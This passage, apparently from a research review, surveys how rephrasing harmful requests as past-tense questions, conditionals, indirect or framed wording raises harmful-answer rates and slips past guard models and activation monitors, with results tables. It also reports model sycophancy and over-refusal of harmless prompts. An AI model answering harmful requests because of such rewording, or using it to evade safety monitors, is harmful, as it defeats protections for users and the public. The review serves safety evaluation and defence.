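Factors other than grammatical mood may explain some of that gap. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for varied instructions, and one of the examples they gave it rewrote a how-to question as a request for a poem. A harmless equivalent would be changing "How do I descale a kettle?" to "Write a poem about ways to descale a kettle." The instruction-trained models were therefore trained to refuse a wider range of tasks, which probably helped them on the test. The test requests were also mostly instructions, built from a few fixed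 openings, and the one set of harmful questions came from a different source, so carry-over from instructions to questions remains largely unmeasured.

The model's over-refusals hint that refusal carries over from instructions to questions. After training on 2,000 safety instructions, it gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless test questions, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", apparently because of words like "shoot". The models tested were small ones from 2023, and none was trained on more than 2,000 safety examples, so the effects may be larger or smaller in later systems.

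### Questions that ask for something else

Bianchi and colleagues also turned instructions into opinion questions by replacing the opening words with "Do you think that". As a harmless example, "Write a reason why cats are better than dogs" would become "Do you think that cats are better than dogs?" Every model, including the one with no safety training, gave safer replies to the opinion questions.

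This is weak evidence that refusal is stronger for questions, because the instruction is for persuasive text and the question is about the model's own view. "No, I don't" answers the question completely, and a debating coach could say that and still write the argument. In Searle's terms, both prompts are directives, but they direct the hearer to perform different speech acts. A question that matched the instruction would be "What reasons are there to think that cats are better than dogs?"

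Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024), in *SG-Bench*, compared how often models produce harmful answers with how well they judge them. They put 1,442 harmful requests to 13 models and then built two judging tasks from each request. In the first, the model chose the better of two answers, a refusal and a harmful reply. In the second, it labelled a single answer safe or unsafe. No model failed on more than 2.7% of the plain requests, and GPT-4 Turbo never failed. GPT-4 Turbo's failure rates on the two judging tasks were 6% and 15%. Llama-3 8B's were 66% and 43%, compared with 2% on the plain requests.

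A failure on a judging task is only a wrong label or, in some cases, a refusal to choose, and a model that guessed would fail half the time. Llama-2 13B failed on 32% of the two-way choices, including 14% where it declined to choose. Adding three worked examples to the prompt cut Llama-3 8B's failure rate on the same task from 66% to 23%, which suggests that much of the difficulty was understanding the task. These results matter to developers who use a chat model as a guard or a judge, but they are weak evidence of whether refusal holds when a request changes form.

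Changing the aim of a request can matter more than changing its grammar. Jordan rewrote 265 requests for usable content that recent models had refused, so that they asked for an explanation of the same topic instead. The model then answered 263 of them on all four tries. Answering is usually right, because the explanation contains nothing the user could put to harmful use. But a model used to rewrite commands as questions can accidentally change their aim in the same way, and an experimenter who counted only refusals would then mistake the result for a large effect of grammar.

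### Past and future tense

The best-known result about sentence form concerns tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) turned the 100 harmful commands in JBB-Behaviors into past-tense questions. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests. It gave harmful answers to 57% of the past-tense questions on the first try and 88% within 20 tries, each with a new rewording. The table gives the 20-try results for ten models, as judged by GPT-4.

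| Model | Direct request | Past-tense question | Future-tense question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

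Future-tense requests drew fewer harmful answers than past-tense ones on every model, but usually far more than direct requests. The two o1 models, early reasoning models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, still gave harmful answers to about four in five past-tense requests. Llama-3 8B gave the fewest harmful answers to past-tense requests, but it ran with a safety instruction in its system prompt.

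The percentages depend heavily on the judge. When Llama-3 70B judged the same past-tense answers, GPT-4o's rate was 65% and o1-preview's was 50%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also noticed that many of the o1 answers would be less useful to an attacker. For instance, when a request to write an article was rephrased in the past tense, the model might give general information about how to write one.

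The past-tense attack worked less well on very specific requests, such as a poem on a particular event, than on requests for general knowledge. This is predictable, because some specific requests have no natural past-tense version. "Write a limerick about my cat" might become "How did people write limericks about their cats?", which is a question about the history of the limerick. Success was close to 100% for most models on hacking and fraud, and lower on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. The researchers suggest that requests in those last three categories contain more words that mark them as harmful in any tense.

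With GPT-4o, 12 of the 100 requests failed on all 20 tries. If every request had a 57% chance of success on each try, practically all would have succeeded at least once. Rewording a request as a past-tense question therefore works for many requests but makes no difference to others.

The o1 models also came with input filters, which blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The filters and the models both missed harmful requests in the past tense, so the filters added less protection than their block rate on direct requests would suggest.

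Andriushchenko and Flammarion contrasted these results with earlier findings that safety training in English carries over to other languages, even though a change of tense looks much smaller than a change of language to a human reader. They also found that fine-tuning on past-tense refusals makes models refuse past-tense requests too. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports that the past tense still raises attack success rates on image generators, though the rate on GPT-Image-2 was 26% with only two queries per request.

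### Eight forms on sixteen models

Most harmful requests in safety tests are commands, but people often ask in other ways. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) found that commands made up 34% of sampled real prompts in 2023 and 28% in 2025, while questions that seek information made up 32% and 31%. A test of whether a model refuses commands therefore covers a form used in less than a third of the 2025 sample.

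Klerings and colleagues ran the widest comparison of grammatical forms, testing 16 open models of up to 70 billion parameters, a smaller and a larger one from each of eight families. Every model had a much higher ASR@10 for at least one other form than for commands. The largest increase over commands ranged from 15 points for Tulu-3 70B to 71 points for Apertus 8B, and the conditional had the highest rate each time.

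Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and DeepSeek families, the larger model had a wider gap between commands and conditionals. But a wider gap does not always mean more harmful answers, because a model that learns to refuse every command while still answering the same share of conditionals will have a wider gap but give fewer harmful answers overall.

The researchers studied Gemma-2 2B, a small model, in more detail. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests it answered and how many of 100 harmless lookalikes it refused.

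| Form | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 25 |
| Statement | 2 | 30 |
| Passive question | 10 | 8 |
| Present question | 11 | 16 |
| Future question | 12 | 16 |
| Past question | 17 | 17 |
| Nominalized | 21 | 13 |
| Conditional | 24 | 8 |

Here refusal carries over almost completely from commands to statements such as "I would like to know how to descale a kettle". It carries over less well to questions and least well to conditionals, though the model still refused 76 of the 100 harmful conditionals. For these counts, the model answered each request once, always choosing the likeliest next word. When it answered each request ten times with some randomness, the gap between commands and the form it refused least often grew from 24 points to 60.

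Both mood and tense contribute. Moving from a command to a present-tense question added 11 harmful answers out of 100, and moving that question into the past added 6 more. The increase of 6 could be chance, since it comes from one model, but Klerings and colleagues also found an effect of each step in their wider evaluation. The future-tense question drew about as many harmful answers as the present-tense one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared future-tense questions with commands in 2024, so much of the rise they found may have come from using a question instead of a command.

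The right-hand column of the table shows that Gemma-2 2B refused 25 harmless commands but only 8 harmless conditionals, so it was more willing to answer conditionals in general, not just harmful ones. Subtracting the number of harmful requests it answered from the number of harmless ones it answered gives a rough measure of how well it told the two apart. This difference was 75 for commands, 68 for conditionals and 82 for passive questions. By this measure, the model distinguished harmful from harmless requests about equally well in most forms, but it refused more readily in some forms than in others. This is one small model and a crude measure, but the results suggest that developers could lower the rate of harmful answers to conditionals by accepting some more over-refusal, and that they have more room to do so with conditionals than with commands.

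Incomplete carry-over explains at most part of the gap, because conditionals did worse than statements even in the model that Klerings and colleagues trained without refusal examples. But when they trained a model to refuse only commands, statements were well protected and conditionals were poorly protected, which is what incomplete carry-over would produce.

The evaluation was entirely in English. It used the same 100 harmful requests as Andriushchenko and Flammarion, so the two studies' agreement on tense is not fully independent. A different set of requests might change the order of the middle forms, which are close together, but is less likely to change the result for conditionals, on which all 16 models agreed.

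### Closed and more recent models

A test of larger commercial models gave less worrying results. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put 370 harmful requests to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They used the original wording of each request and four variants: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question. The last variant is closest to the conditional in *Mood Matters*.

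No rewording increased harmful answers on every model. Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, 6 were statistically significant, and most of those showed fewer harmful answers. The indirect question cut harmful answers from 18.9% to 6.8% on DeepSeek-V3 and from 14.9% to 7.3% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It raised them by about one percentage point on the two GPT-4o models, which is well within chance.

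For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate fell by ten percentage points on the indirect questions, but its rate of harmful answers halved, presumably because many hypothetical questions can be answered in general terms. A researcher who measured only refusals would have concluded that the indirect questions made the model less safe.

Individual requests also changed in ways the averages don't show. Between 5% and 13% of the requests that got a safe answer in the original wording got a harmful one in at least one of the other four wordings. Chance does not explain this, because when the researchers repeated the original wording five times on two of the models, no request changed from safe to unsafe. Between 6% and 18% of harmless requests also went from answered to refused in at least one rewording. For these models, a change of form seems to change which requests fail more than it raises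 the number of failures.

Several differences in method could explain why Klerings and colleagues found a much larger effect than Zhou and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues took one answer per request with randomness set to zero, while the main figures in *Mood Matters* count a request as successful if any of ten tries succeeds. That choice alone more than doubled the gap on Gemma-2 2B. Zhou and colleagues also counted an answer as harmful only if it was useful in practice. Their comparisons could detect only fairly lopsided effects, so they could have missed a moderate rise for one form. The models they tested may also be better trained, but the two studies have no models in common, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference this explains.

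None of these models is at the frontier at the end of 2026. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a broader test on 17 systems, including eight set-ups of the Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. It uses all 20 rewordings from SORRY-Bench, a public refusal benchmark, among them persuasion techniques and ciphers. Low scores on the ciphers are ambiguous, because a model that cannot write in a cipher gets the same score as one that refuses. The paper also reports results mainly by family of rewording and by the worst single rewording, so the effect of grammatical mood is hard to isolate.

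Nobody appears to have published the eight-form comparison for the current leading models. Jordan's test included recent ones, such as Claude Opus 5, but it changed what the user was asking for. The large gaps in *Mood Matters* are therefore good evidence about open models of up to 70 billion parameters, but only a reason to suspect similar gaps in other models. The comparison would cost little to run, since eight forms of 200 requests, with ten answers each, come to 16,000 short replies per model.

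### Sycophancy and the safer form

Form also affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, but the forms rank in a different order. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, wrote 40 yes-or-no questions with no settled answer, such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" They turned each into ten statements asserting the claim or its opposite. Some were plain ("Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta"), and others began with "I believe that" or "I am convinced that", or attributed the view to "the user".

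GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times. Two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 15 on flattery, excessive agreement and three similar faults. Answers to questions scored close to zero, while answers to statements scored higher by 24% of the scale, and the score rose with the user's certainty. "I believe" also drew more sycophancy than "the user believes".

The measure itself partly explains the difference between questions and statements, because a user who asks whether al dente pasta is better has not expressed a view for the model to agree with too eagerly. The effect of certainty is harder to explain this way, since all the prompts that tested it express a view. Two of the three models tested also served as the judges, which is a weakness, although the analysis allowed for differences between judges.

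Rewriting users' statements as questions reduced sycophancy, whether a separate model did the rewriting or the answering model did it before replying. Both methods worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and using a separate model worked best. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* page therefore suggests that developers add a rewriting instruction to their system prompts and that users ask questions instead of stating beliefs.

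Open models refuse harmful commands and statements more reliably than harmful questions, so a developer who turned every input into a question to reduce flattery might weaken refusal. Dubois and colleagues did not test harmful requests, so nobody knows how much this would weaken refusal. Checking the user's original wording for harm before rewriting it should avoid most of the problem.

The word "statement" covers two different acts in this comparison. "I would like to know how to descale a kettle" is a request, while "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta" is an assertion that invites agreement. Both are declarative, so part of the contrast between refusal and sycophancy may come from the difference between requesting and asserting rather than from grammatical mood.

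Commands provide a second comparison. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, added a short remark to each prompt that pushed the model towards one answer or away from it. The remark could be a statement, a question or a command, and it could sound more or less certain. The model had to reply with a single word or letter, so the researchers needed no judge. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

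S = log₁₀ [P(A | push towards A) / P(A | push away from A)],

where P(A | ...) is the share of prompts on which the model gives answer A after that push. A score of 0 means that the push made no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model chose A ten times as often when pushed towards it.

Confident commands had the strongest effect across the six models, and questions generally had the weakest. When Llama 4 Scout had to choose the better of two answers, confident commands produced a score of 1.83, meaning it chose A about 68 times as often. For questions, the score stayed near zero however certain they sounded. So open models refuse harmful requests most reliably when they are phrased as commands, but commands also sway models most when a user is pressing an opinion.

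Sycophancy has also been measured on much newer models than refusal has. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) asked 106 models to confirm everyday choices, such as a name for a cat. Older models tended to agree slightly more with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with "Is Luna the better choice?" Many newer models agreed less with the "right?" wording, by 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But when the user said "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average.

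The user reveals the same preference in both wordings, but the newer models resisted it only when the user expressed it with "right?". Parikh could not tell whether training against sycophancy had caused this. If it had, the training carried over to "correct?", which had nearly the same effect as "right?", but not to a preference stated in a separate sentence.

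## Indirect requests

An indirect request often takes longer to say than a command, and the hearer may not recognize it as a request. People still make them frequently, and the two best-known explanations are politeness and deniability.

### Politeness

*Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) bases its theory on "face", the social standing that people try to protect in conversation. People want others' approval and the freedom to act as they choose. A command threatens the hearer's freedom because it assumes that she will obey. Even a mild request may force her to refuse and look selfish. Speakers therefore soften a request more when the favour is large, when they don't know the hearer well, or when she has power over them. For example, someone will apologize before asking to use a stranger's laptop, but not before asking a spouse for the time.

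"Can you pass the salt?" is polite but still on the record, because nobody who says it at dinner can plausibly deny asking for salt. "The chowder is pretty bland" is off the record, so the hearer can agree about the chowder and do nothing without publicly refusing anything. Brown and Levinson considered such hints the politest requests of all. In *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2007) reports that experiments confirmed much of their theory but not this part. Participants rated hints as much less polite than openly deferential requests. A hint makes the hearer work out what the speaker wants, and it can make the speaker sound devious.

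Politeness is a weaker explanation for indirect requests when the hearer is a program. *How To Do Things With Prompts* compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found fewer politeness markers, such as "please", in the 2025 set. But the share of prompts that did not state the wanted action, as in "Here's the song" instead of "Translate the song", rose by 14.9 percentage points. The researchers suggest that users have learned how much the system can infer. More than half of the prompts came from the middle of a conversation, where earlier messages often make the action obvious. Implicit requests are therefore an ordinary way to use a chatbot, and a model that treated them as suspicious would refuse many harmless ones.

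### Deniability

*The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) explains veiled threats and bribes by supposing that the speaker doesn't know whether the hearer will cooperate. Politeness doesn't explain them, because they do the hearer no kindness. The paper's main example is a driver who has run a red light and is thinking of bribing the police officer.

| Driver's choice | Corrupt officer | Honest officer |
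|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Ticket | Ticket |
| Offer a bribe openly | Driver goes free | Arrest |
| Hint at a bribe | Driver goes free | Ticket |

The hint combines the best outcome in each column. To work out when it pays, let q be the share of officers who are honest, c₀ the cost of the bribe, c₁ the cost of the ticket and c₂ the cost of an arrest, with c₀ < c₁ < c₂. Suppose that a corrupt officer responds to a fairly vague offer, while an honest one makes an arrest only if the offer is explicit. The driver's expected costs are then:

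- Silence: c₁
- A hint: qc₁ + (1 − q)c₀
- An open offer: qc₂ + (1 − q)c₀

If a bribe costs $50, a ticket $200 and an arrest $5,000, and 10% of officers are honest, then saying nothing costs the driver $200, hinting at a bribe costs $65 on average, and offering one openly costs $545 on average.

A hint is the driver's cheapest choice only because the two kinds of officer respond at different levels of directness. If both became steadily more likely to act as the offer became more direct, and at the same rate, hinting would never be the cheapest choice. The driver should then say nothing when q is above (c₁ − c₀)/(c₂ − c₀), which is about 3% with these costs, and make an open offer when q is lower. If every officer were corrupt, an open offer would cost no more than a hint. Pinker and colleagues think people would often hint even then, because an open offer removes all doubt about what the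 speaker meant and so is harder to take back.

An honest officer hesitates to arrest a driver who says "maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here", because innocent drivers say such things too and arresting one of them would be a serious mistake. This makes it easier for drivers who mean the words as a bribe to get away with it. Chatbot users with bad aims benefit in a similar way from the harmless users who phrase questions as they do. If a developer made a model refuse every vague or hypothetical question, it would block many harmless users in order to stop a few people with bad aims.

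The comparison with bribery is imperfect, since a chatbot user who gets a refusal can usually try again. Indirect wording can still help that user if it is explicit enough for the model to understand the request but not explicit enough for the model to recognize it as harmful, in which case the model will answer.

### One request at three levels of explicitness

Sripad Karne, in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how much this matters for harmful requests. The study varies explicitness, which is how openly the wording states the aim of a request. A harmless example is a host who wants to pass off a bought cake as homemade:

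| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Indirect | How might a host with no time to bake still impress guests who love home baking? |
| Direct | How can I make a bought cake look homemade? |
| Blunt | Help me fool my guests into believing that I baked a cake I bought. |

Karne took 714 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, kept each original wording at the level of explicitness it already matched, and had a language model write the versions for the other levels. Claude Opus 5, the main rewriting model, was also one of the two judges, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the other. The judges scored every version for explicitness from 1 to 10 and checked that it asked for the same thing in the same detail. A set of versions passed only if its scores rose by at least two points from each level to the next and both judges agreed that the aim was unchanged.

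The final set had 647 requests. Of the requests left out, the rewriting model had refused to reword 29, mostly on biological topics, and some had no usable softer or blunter version. The results therefore don't cover requests whose harm is obvious in any wording.

The two human annotators who checked the aim of 100 sets also ranked the versions by explicitness. They ranked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of sets. They reproduced the full order in only 38% and 33%, mostly because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The indirect and direct versions were therefore much easier to tell apart by explicitness than the direct and blunt versions.

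Karne ran each version eight times on Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted it as answered if at least one reply gave the requested help. The table also includes a second open model, Qwen3-32B.

| Version | Answered by Gemma-4-31B | Answered by Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 340 of 647 (53%) | 482 of 647 (74%) |
| Direct | 71 of 647 (11%) | 114 of 647 (18%) |
| Blunt | 12 of 647 (2%) | 27 of 647 (4%) |

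Gemma-4-31B answered 28 times as many indirect versions as blunt ones, and it answered more indirect versions in all three benchmarks. It answered 60 of the 647 requests in their original wording, so testing it on the benchmarks as published would have given a failure rate of 9%.

As with ASR@10, counting a version as a success if any of its eight tries succeeds gives higher rates than a single try would. Gemma-4-31B's single-try rate on indirect versions could be anywhere from about 9%, if it was equally likely to answer every version, to 53%, if it always answered some versions and never answered the rest. The comparison between levels is still fair because every version got eight tries.

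### Whether the indirect request is milder

An indirect request may ask for less than a blunt one, in which case the model is right to answer it. Karne tested this on the 344 "flipped" requests, which Gemma-4-31B refused all eight times in their blunt version but answered in a softer one. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original blunt request. For 297 of the 344 (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

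The human annotators were even more likely to count the answers as successes. They read 200 answers to flipped requests, saw only the original request beside each, and judged whether the answer fulfilled that request in a usable form. One annotator said yes for all 198 answers they rated, and the other for 194 of 200. Softer wording therefore rarely led the model to give a harmless answer to a different question.

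A narrower version of the objection still holds. Blunt versions could mention that the act was illegal or that the user hoped to get away with it, while indirect ones could supply an innocent-sounding reason. Someone who saw only the wording would reasonably think worse of the user who sent the blunt version. That may explain part of the fall from 71 answers to 12, since the direct versions left out any bad intent. But if the information itself is dangerous, an answer does the same damage whatever the user's intent appears to be.

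Zhou and colleagues found that asking indirectly or hypothetically reduced harmful answers from DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which seems to contradict Karne's result. However, they tested different models from Karne's and took one answer per request with no randomness, so they would have missed requests that succeed only occasionally. Karne's checks also rejected any rewrite that lost a detail of the original, so the model had less room to reply in general terms.

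### What the guards flag

Karne also tested four guard models that read the text of a request: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before classifying the request.

Guards can be compared fairly only if they raise the same number of false alarms, since a guard that flagged everything would catch every harmful request. Karne ran each guard on 10,000 ordinary opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and set its threshold so that it flagged 100 of them, a false-positive rate of 1%. Developers have good reason to keep this rate low, because a service that received a million harmless messages a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them at 1% and 100,000 at 10%.

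The rate also depends on who uses the service. With the same thresholds, the seven monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. Karne kept each WildChat threshold fixed for all three levels of explicitness, so the differences between levels in the table come from the wording.

| Guard | Indirect versions flagged | Direct versions flagged | Blunt versions flagged | Flagged among indirect versions the model refused | Flagged among indirect versions the model answered |
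|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 55% |

As the wording got softer, all four guards flagged fewer requests and the model answered more. Of the 344 flipped requests, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 and Llama Guard 3 missed 321. Three monitors that read the model's internal activity instead of the text each missed between 259 and 270.

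### Why the usual score hides the problem

Developers normally judge a guard by its recall, the share of harmful requests in a benchmark that it flags. Karne argues that they should measure recall only on the requests that the protected model would answer, because flagging a request that the model would refuse anyway adds little.

Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of the direct versions overall. It flagged 83% of the 576 that the model had refused, but only 35% of the 71 that the model had answered. If it had missed all 71, its overall recall would still have been about 74%. A score for the whole benchmark therefore gives almost no information about how well the guard catches the requests that the model answers, which are the ones the service needs it for.

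Flagging a refused request can still be useful, because a request that failed eight times may succeed on the ninth try. A service may also want to know which users keep sending harmful requests. These are reasons to report both kinds of recall.

The gap might also arise because models answer the milder requests and guards flag the more serious ones, whatever the wording. Karne therefore compared requests within eight categories of harm. Pooled across the four guards, recall was higher on refused requests in every category, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. The categories are broad, so refused and answered requests could still differ in seriousness, but the flipped requests avoid this problem because each is compared with itself.

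Guards also differ a lot in how much more often they flag refused requests than answered ones. On indirect versions, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 63% of refused requests and 55% of answered ones, and this gap disappeared when Qwen3-32B was the protected model. The gap was larger on direct versions, where it flagged 78% of the requests that Gemma-4-31B refused and 39% of those that Gemma answered. The guard's verdicts were unstable, so Karne ran it three times and took the majority verdict.

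Lowering the threshold helps some guards more than others. When the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 10%, the number of flipped requests WildGuard missed fell from 177 to 39, but Llama Guard 3 still missed 272.

### Why stacking guards helped little

A service can run two guards and block a request if either one flags it. The best pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 flipped requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair also raised false alarms on 1.8% of harmless messages, because the two guards made some of their mistakes on different messages. When Karne allowed gpt-oss-safeguard alone the same false alarm rate, it missed 116, so adding WildGuard caught only eight more at that rate.

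To keep the pair's false-positive rate at 1%, both guards needed stricter thresholds. The pair then missed 163 flipped requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. None of the 21 pairs of monitors beat the best single monitor under this rule, and all seven combined missed 184. Averaging the two guards' scores did better for one pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, which then missed 133.

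Karne attributes the poor results to monitors missing the same kinds of request, but the figures for the best pair suggest that the stricter thresholds matter more. If the two guards' misses had been unrelated, the pair would still have missed about 149 flipped requests at those thresholds, barely fewer than the 153 that one guard missed on its own. The overlap in their misses added only 14 more.

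### Separating explicitness from mood

Explicitness and mood are different properties, because a question can be blunt and a command can be vague:

| Mood | Aim stated | Aim implied |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Tell me how to fool my guests into thinking I baked this cake. | Suggest something for a host who ran out of time to bake. |
| Question | How do I fool my guests into thinking I baked this cake? | What could a host do after running out of time to bake? |

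*How To Do Things With Prompts* codes directness and explicitness separately. It also counts the plain question "Who wrote this song" as direct, so its scheme covers requests for information, which the scale from cross-cultural pragmatics does not.

Karne's levels differ in both explicitness and form. An indirect version could use a hypothetical, a story, a third person or the passive voice, so the 28-fold difference cannot be attributed to explicitness alone. Length also varied, but it probably doesn't explain the difference. The typical indirect version had 46 tokens, the blunt one 32 and the direct one 20, yet the model answered more of the direct versions than the blunt ones. Zhou and colleagues also mixed explicitness and form by putting indirect and hypothetical questions in one category. Klerings and colleagues came closer to changing grammar alone, although their instructions for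 some forms may also have made those rewrites less explicit.

Word choice can change whether a model refuses, even when the sentence form stays the same. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) replaced a single word with a synonym in harmless prompts that models had been refusing. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models.

Results for statements suggest that leaving the aim unstated weakens refusal more than indirect grammar does. "I would like to know how to descale a kettle" is indirect in Searle's sense, but it states its aim openly. Gemma-2 2B answered only 2 of 100 harmful requests in that form and none of the commands, while the much larger Gemma-4-31B answered more than half of Karne's indirect versions. The evidence is loose because the models differ and one test used a single try while the other used eight. A direct test would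 write every harmful request in all four combinations of mood and explicitness and give each version to the same model the same number of times.

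## Hypotheticals, role-play and quotation

Karne's indirect requests could include a frame, such as a hypothetical or a story, but the study did not test frames separately. A frame can leave the request unchanged or turn it into a request for something else, which may be harmless even if the words inside the frame look alarming.

### Lifting the answer out of its frame

One way to tell these cases apart is to check whether the answer, without the characters, quotation marks or "suppose that", would give the user the same help as an answer to the plain request. If so, the frame changed only the wording, and the model should comply or refuse as it would for the plain request. Otherwise, the user asked for something different, and the model should comply or refuse based on the merits of that request.

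Suppose that a model had to refuse instructions for descaling a kettle. The table applies the test to six framed requests.

| Frame | Request | What remains outside the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional question | If someone's kettle were full of limescale, how would they clean it? | The full method |
| Assigned role | You are a hotel housekeeper. How do you descale the kettles? | The full method |
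| Story | Write a scene in which a grandmother descales a kettle. | The method or only a scene, depending on the detail |
| Historical question | How did people descale kettles in 1900? | The method or only history, depending on the detail |
| Quotation to classify | Is "Descale the kettle" a command or a question? | A remark about grammar |
| Quotation to translate | Translate this descaling guide into French. | The full method, in French |

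Conditionals and assigned roles are the easy cases. Open models refuse conditionals less often than commands, even though the answers contain the same instructions, including the vinegar and the waiting time.

Stories are harder because the model chooses how much detail to include. A grandmother in a story can clean a kettle without mentioning how much vinegar she uses, or she can recite the whole recipe to her grandson. A model can often write the scene and leave out the measurements. Historical questions are similar. An account of when shops began to sell citric acid gives no instructions, but a description of how people removed limescale in 1900 gives a method that still works.

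The test also depends on what the user had before. For example, translating a guide into French gives the entire method to someone who couldn't read the original, but little to someone who could.

Jordan used a similar principle, sorting requests by whether a complete answer would give the user something usable, such as a procedure or a script, or only an opinion or explanation. Two OpenAI models agreed on how to sort 92.0% of 2,490 requests. A model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI agreed on only 75.9% of 399 cases that a model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Models can therefore apply this kind of test to most requests, but they often disagree on borderline ones, where a rule is most needed.

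### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A person who says "Close the window" is using the words to make a request, while a person who says that "Close the window" has three words is only mentioning them and isn't requesting anything.

Reynolds built a pair of harmless prompts on this distinction. One asks whether the quoted string "Output the token BLUE" is a command, and the right answer is that it is. The other gives the command directly, and the right answer is "BLUE". Another prompt asks, hypothetically, whether "output BLUE no matter what" would be an instruction or quoted content in the sentence where it appears. A model that replied "BLUE" would have obeyed words that the user only mentioned.

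A request that involves quotation can still be unsafe. For example, if a model follows a user's request to quote a secret password and count its letters, it reveals the password. Reynolds therefore wants evaluators to record whether the model is allowed to reproduce the quoted words.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers showed models harmful or safe text, and either presented it neutrally or told the models to imitate it. They then measured emergent misalignment, which is bad behaviour that spreads beyond the subject of the harmful examples. With harmful financial text, the rate was 0% when the text was presented neutrally and 66.4% when models were told to imitate it. The rates were 1.6% and 53.9% for sports, and 0.8% and 32.8% for false beliefs. Safe text produced no misalignment in either case.

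These models could read harmful text without acting on it. The large rise when they were told to imitate may only mean that they follow instructions well, as noted in the paper. The experiment also didn't measure refusal, so it can't show whether a model would decline to analyse the same text.

### Fiction and pretence

Fiction complicates the distinction, because a novelist uses words without meaning them in the ordinary way. In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975), Searle argued that a novelist who writes "It was raining" only pretends to assert that it was raining. She doesn't intend to deceive, and readers know the conventions that free her from the usual commitment to truth.

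But a novel can contain real information. Searle pointed out that if Sherlock Holmes took an impossible route between two real places in London, Conan Doyle would have made a mistake about London. A character's method for descaling a kettle can be right or wrong in the same way, and a reader can follow it if it is right.

A request for a story, such as "Write a scene about a kettle", is a sincere directive because the user wants the scene. Searle's account of fiction explains why a model that voices a villain isn't lying, but the villain's speech may still contain something a reader could use.

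### Answering because of the frame, refusing because of the words

A model can make two opposite errors with framed requests. It may give the forbidden kettle method because a grandmother character is the one reciting it, or it may refuse to say whether "Descale the kettle" is a command. Reynolds counts refusing an authorized analysis request as over-refusal, not as a safety success, although such refusals are easy to mistake for caution. Moderators have to quote a message to ask whether it is a threat, and historians of crime have to name crimes.

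Refusals of safe and unsafe prompts often rise or fall together. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on XSTest. This public dataset has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts built from the same surface templates. With no system prompt, the model refused 13.2% of the safe prompts and 59.0% of the unsafe ones. With a long system prompt about supportive refusals, those figures rose to 24.0% and 78.5%.

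They also fine-tuned the model on supportive refusals in five areas of risk, including suicide and violence. The model learned to give such refusals without learning when they were appropriate. It refused only 3.6% of the safe prompts, but also only 17.0% of the unsafe ones. In the areas it was trained on, it sometimes treated factual questions as crises, and victims and witnesses as people planning harm.

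### A teaching frame in DeflectBench

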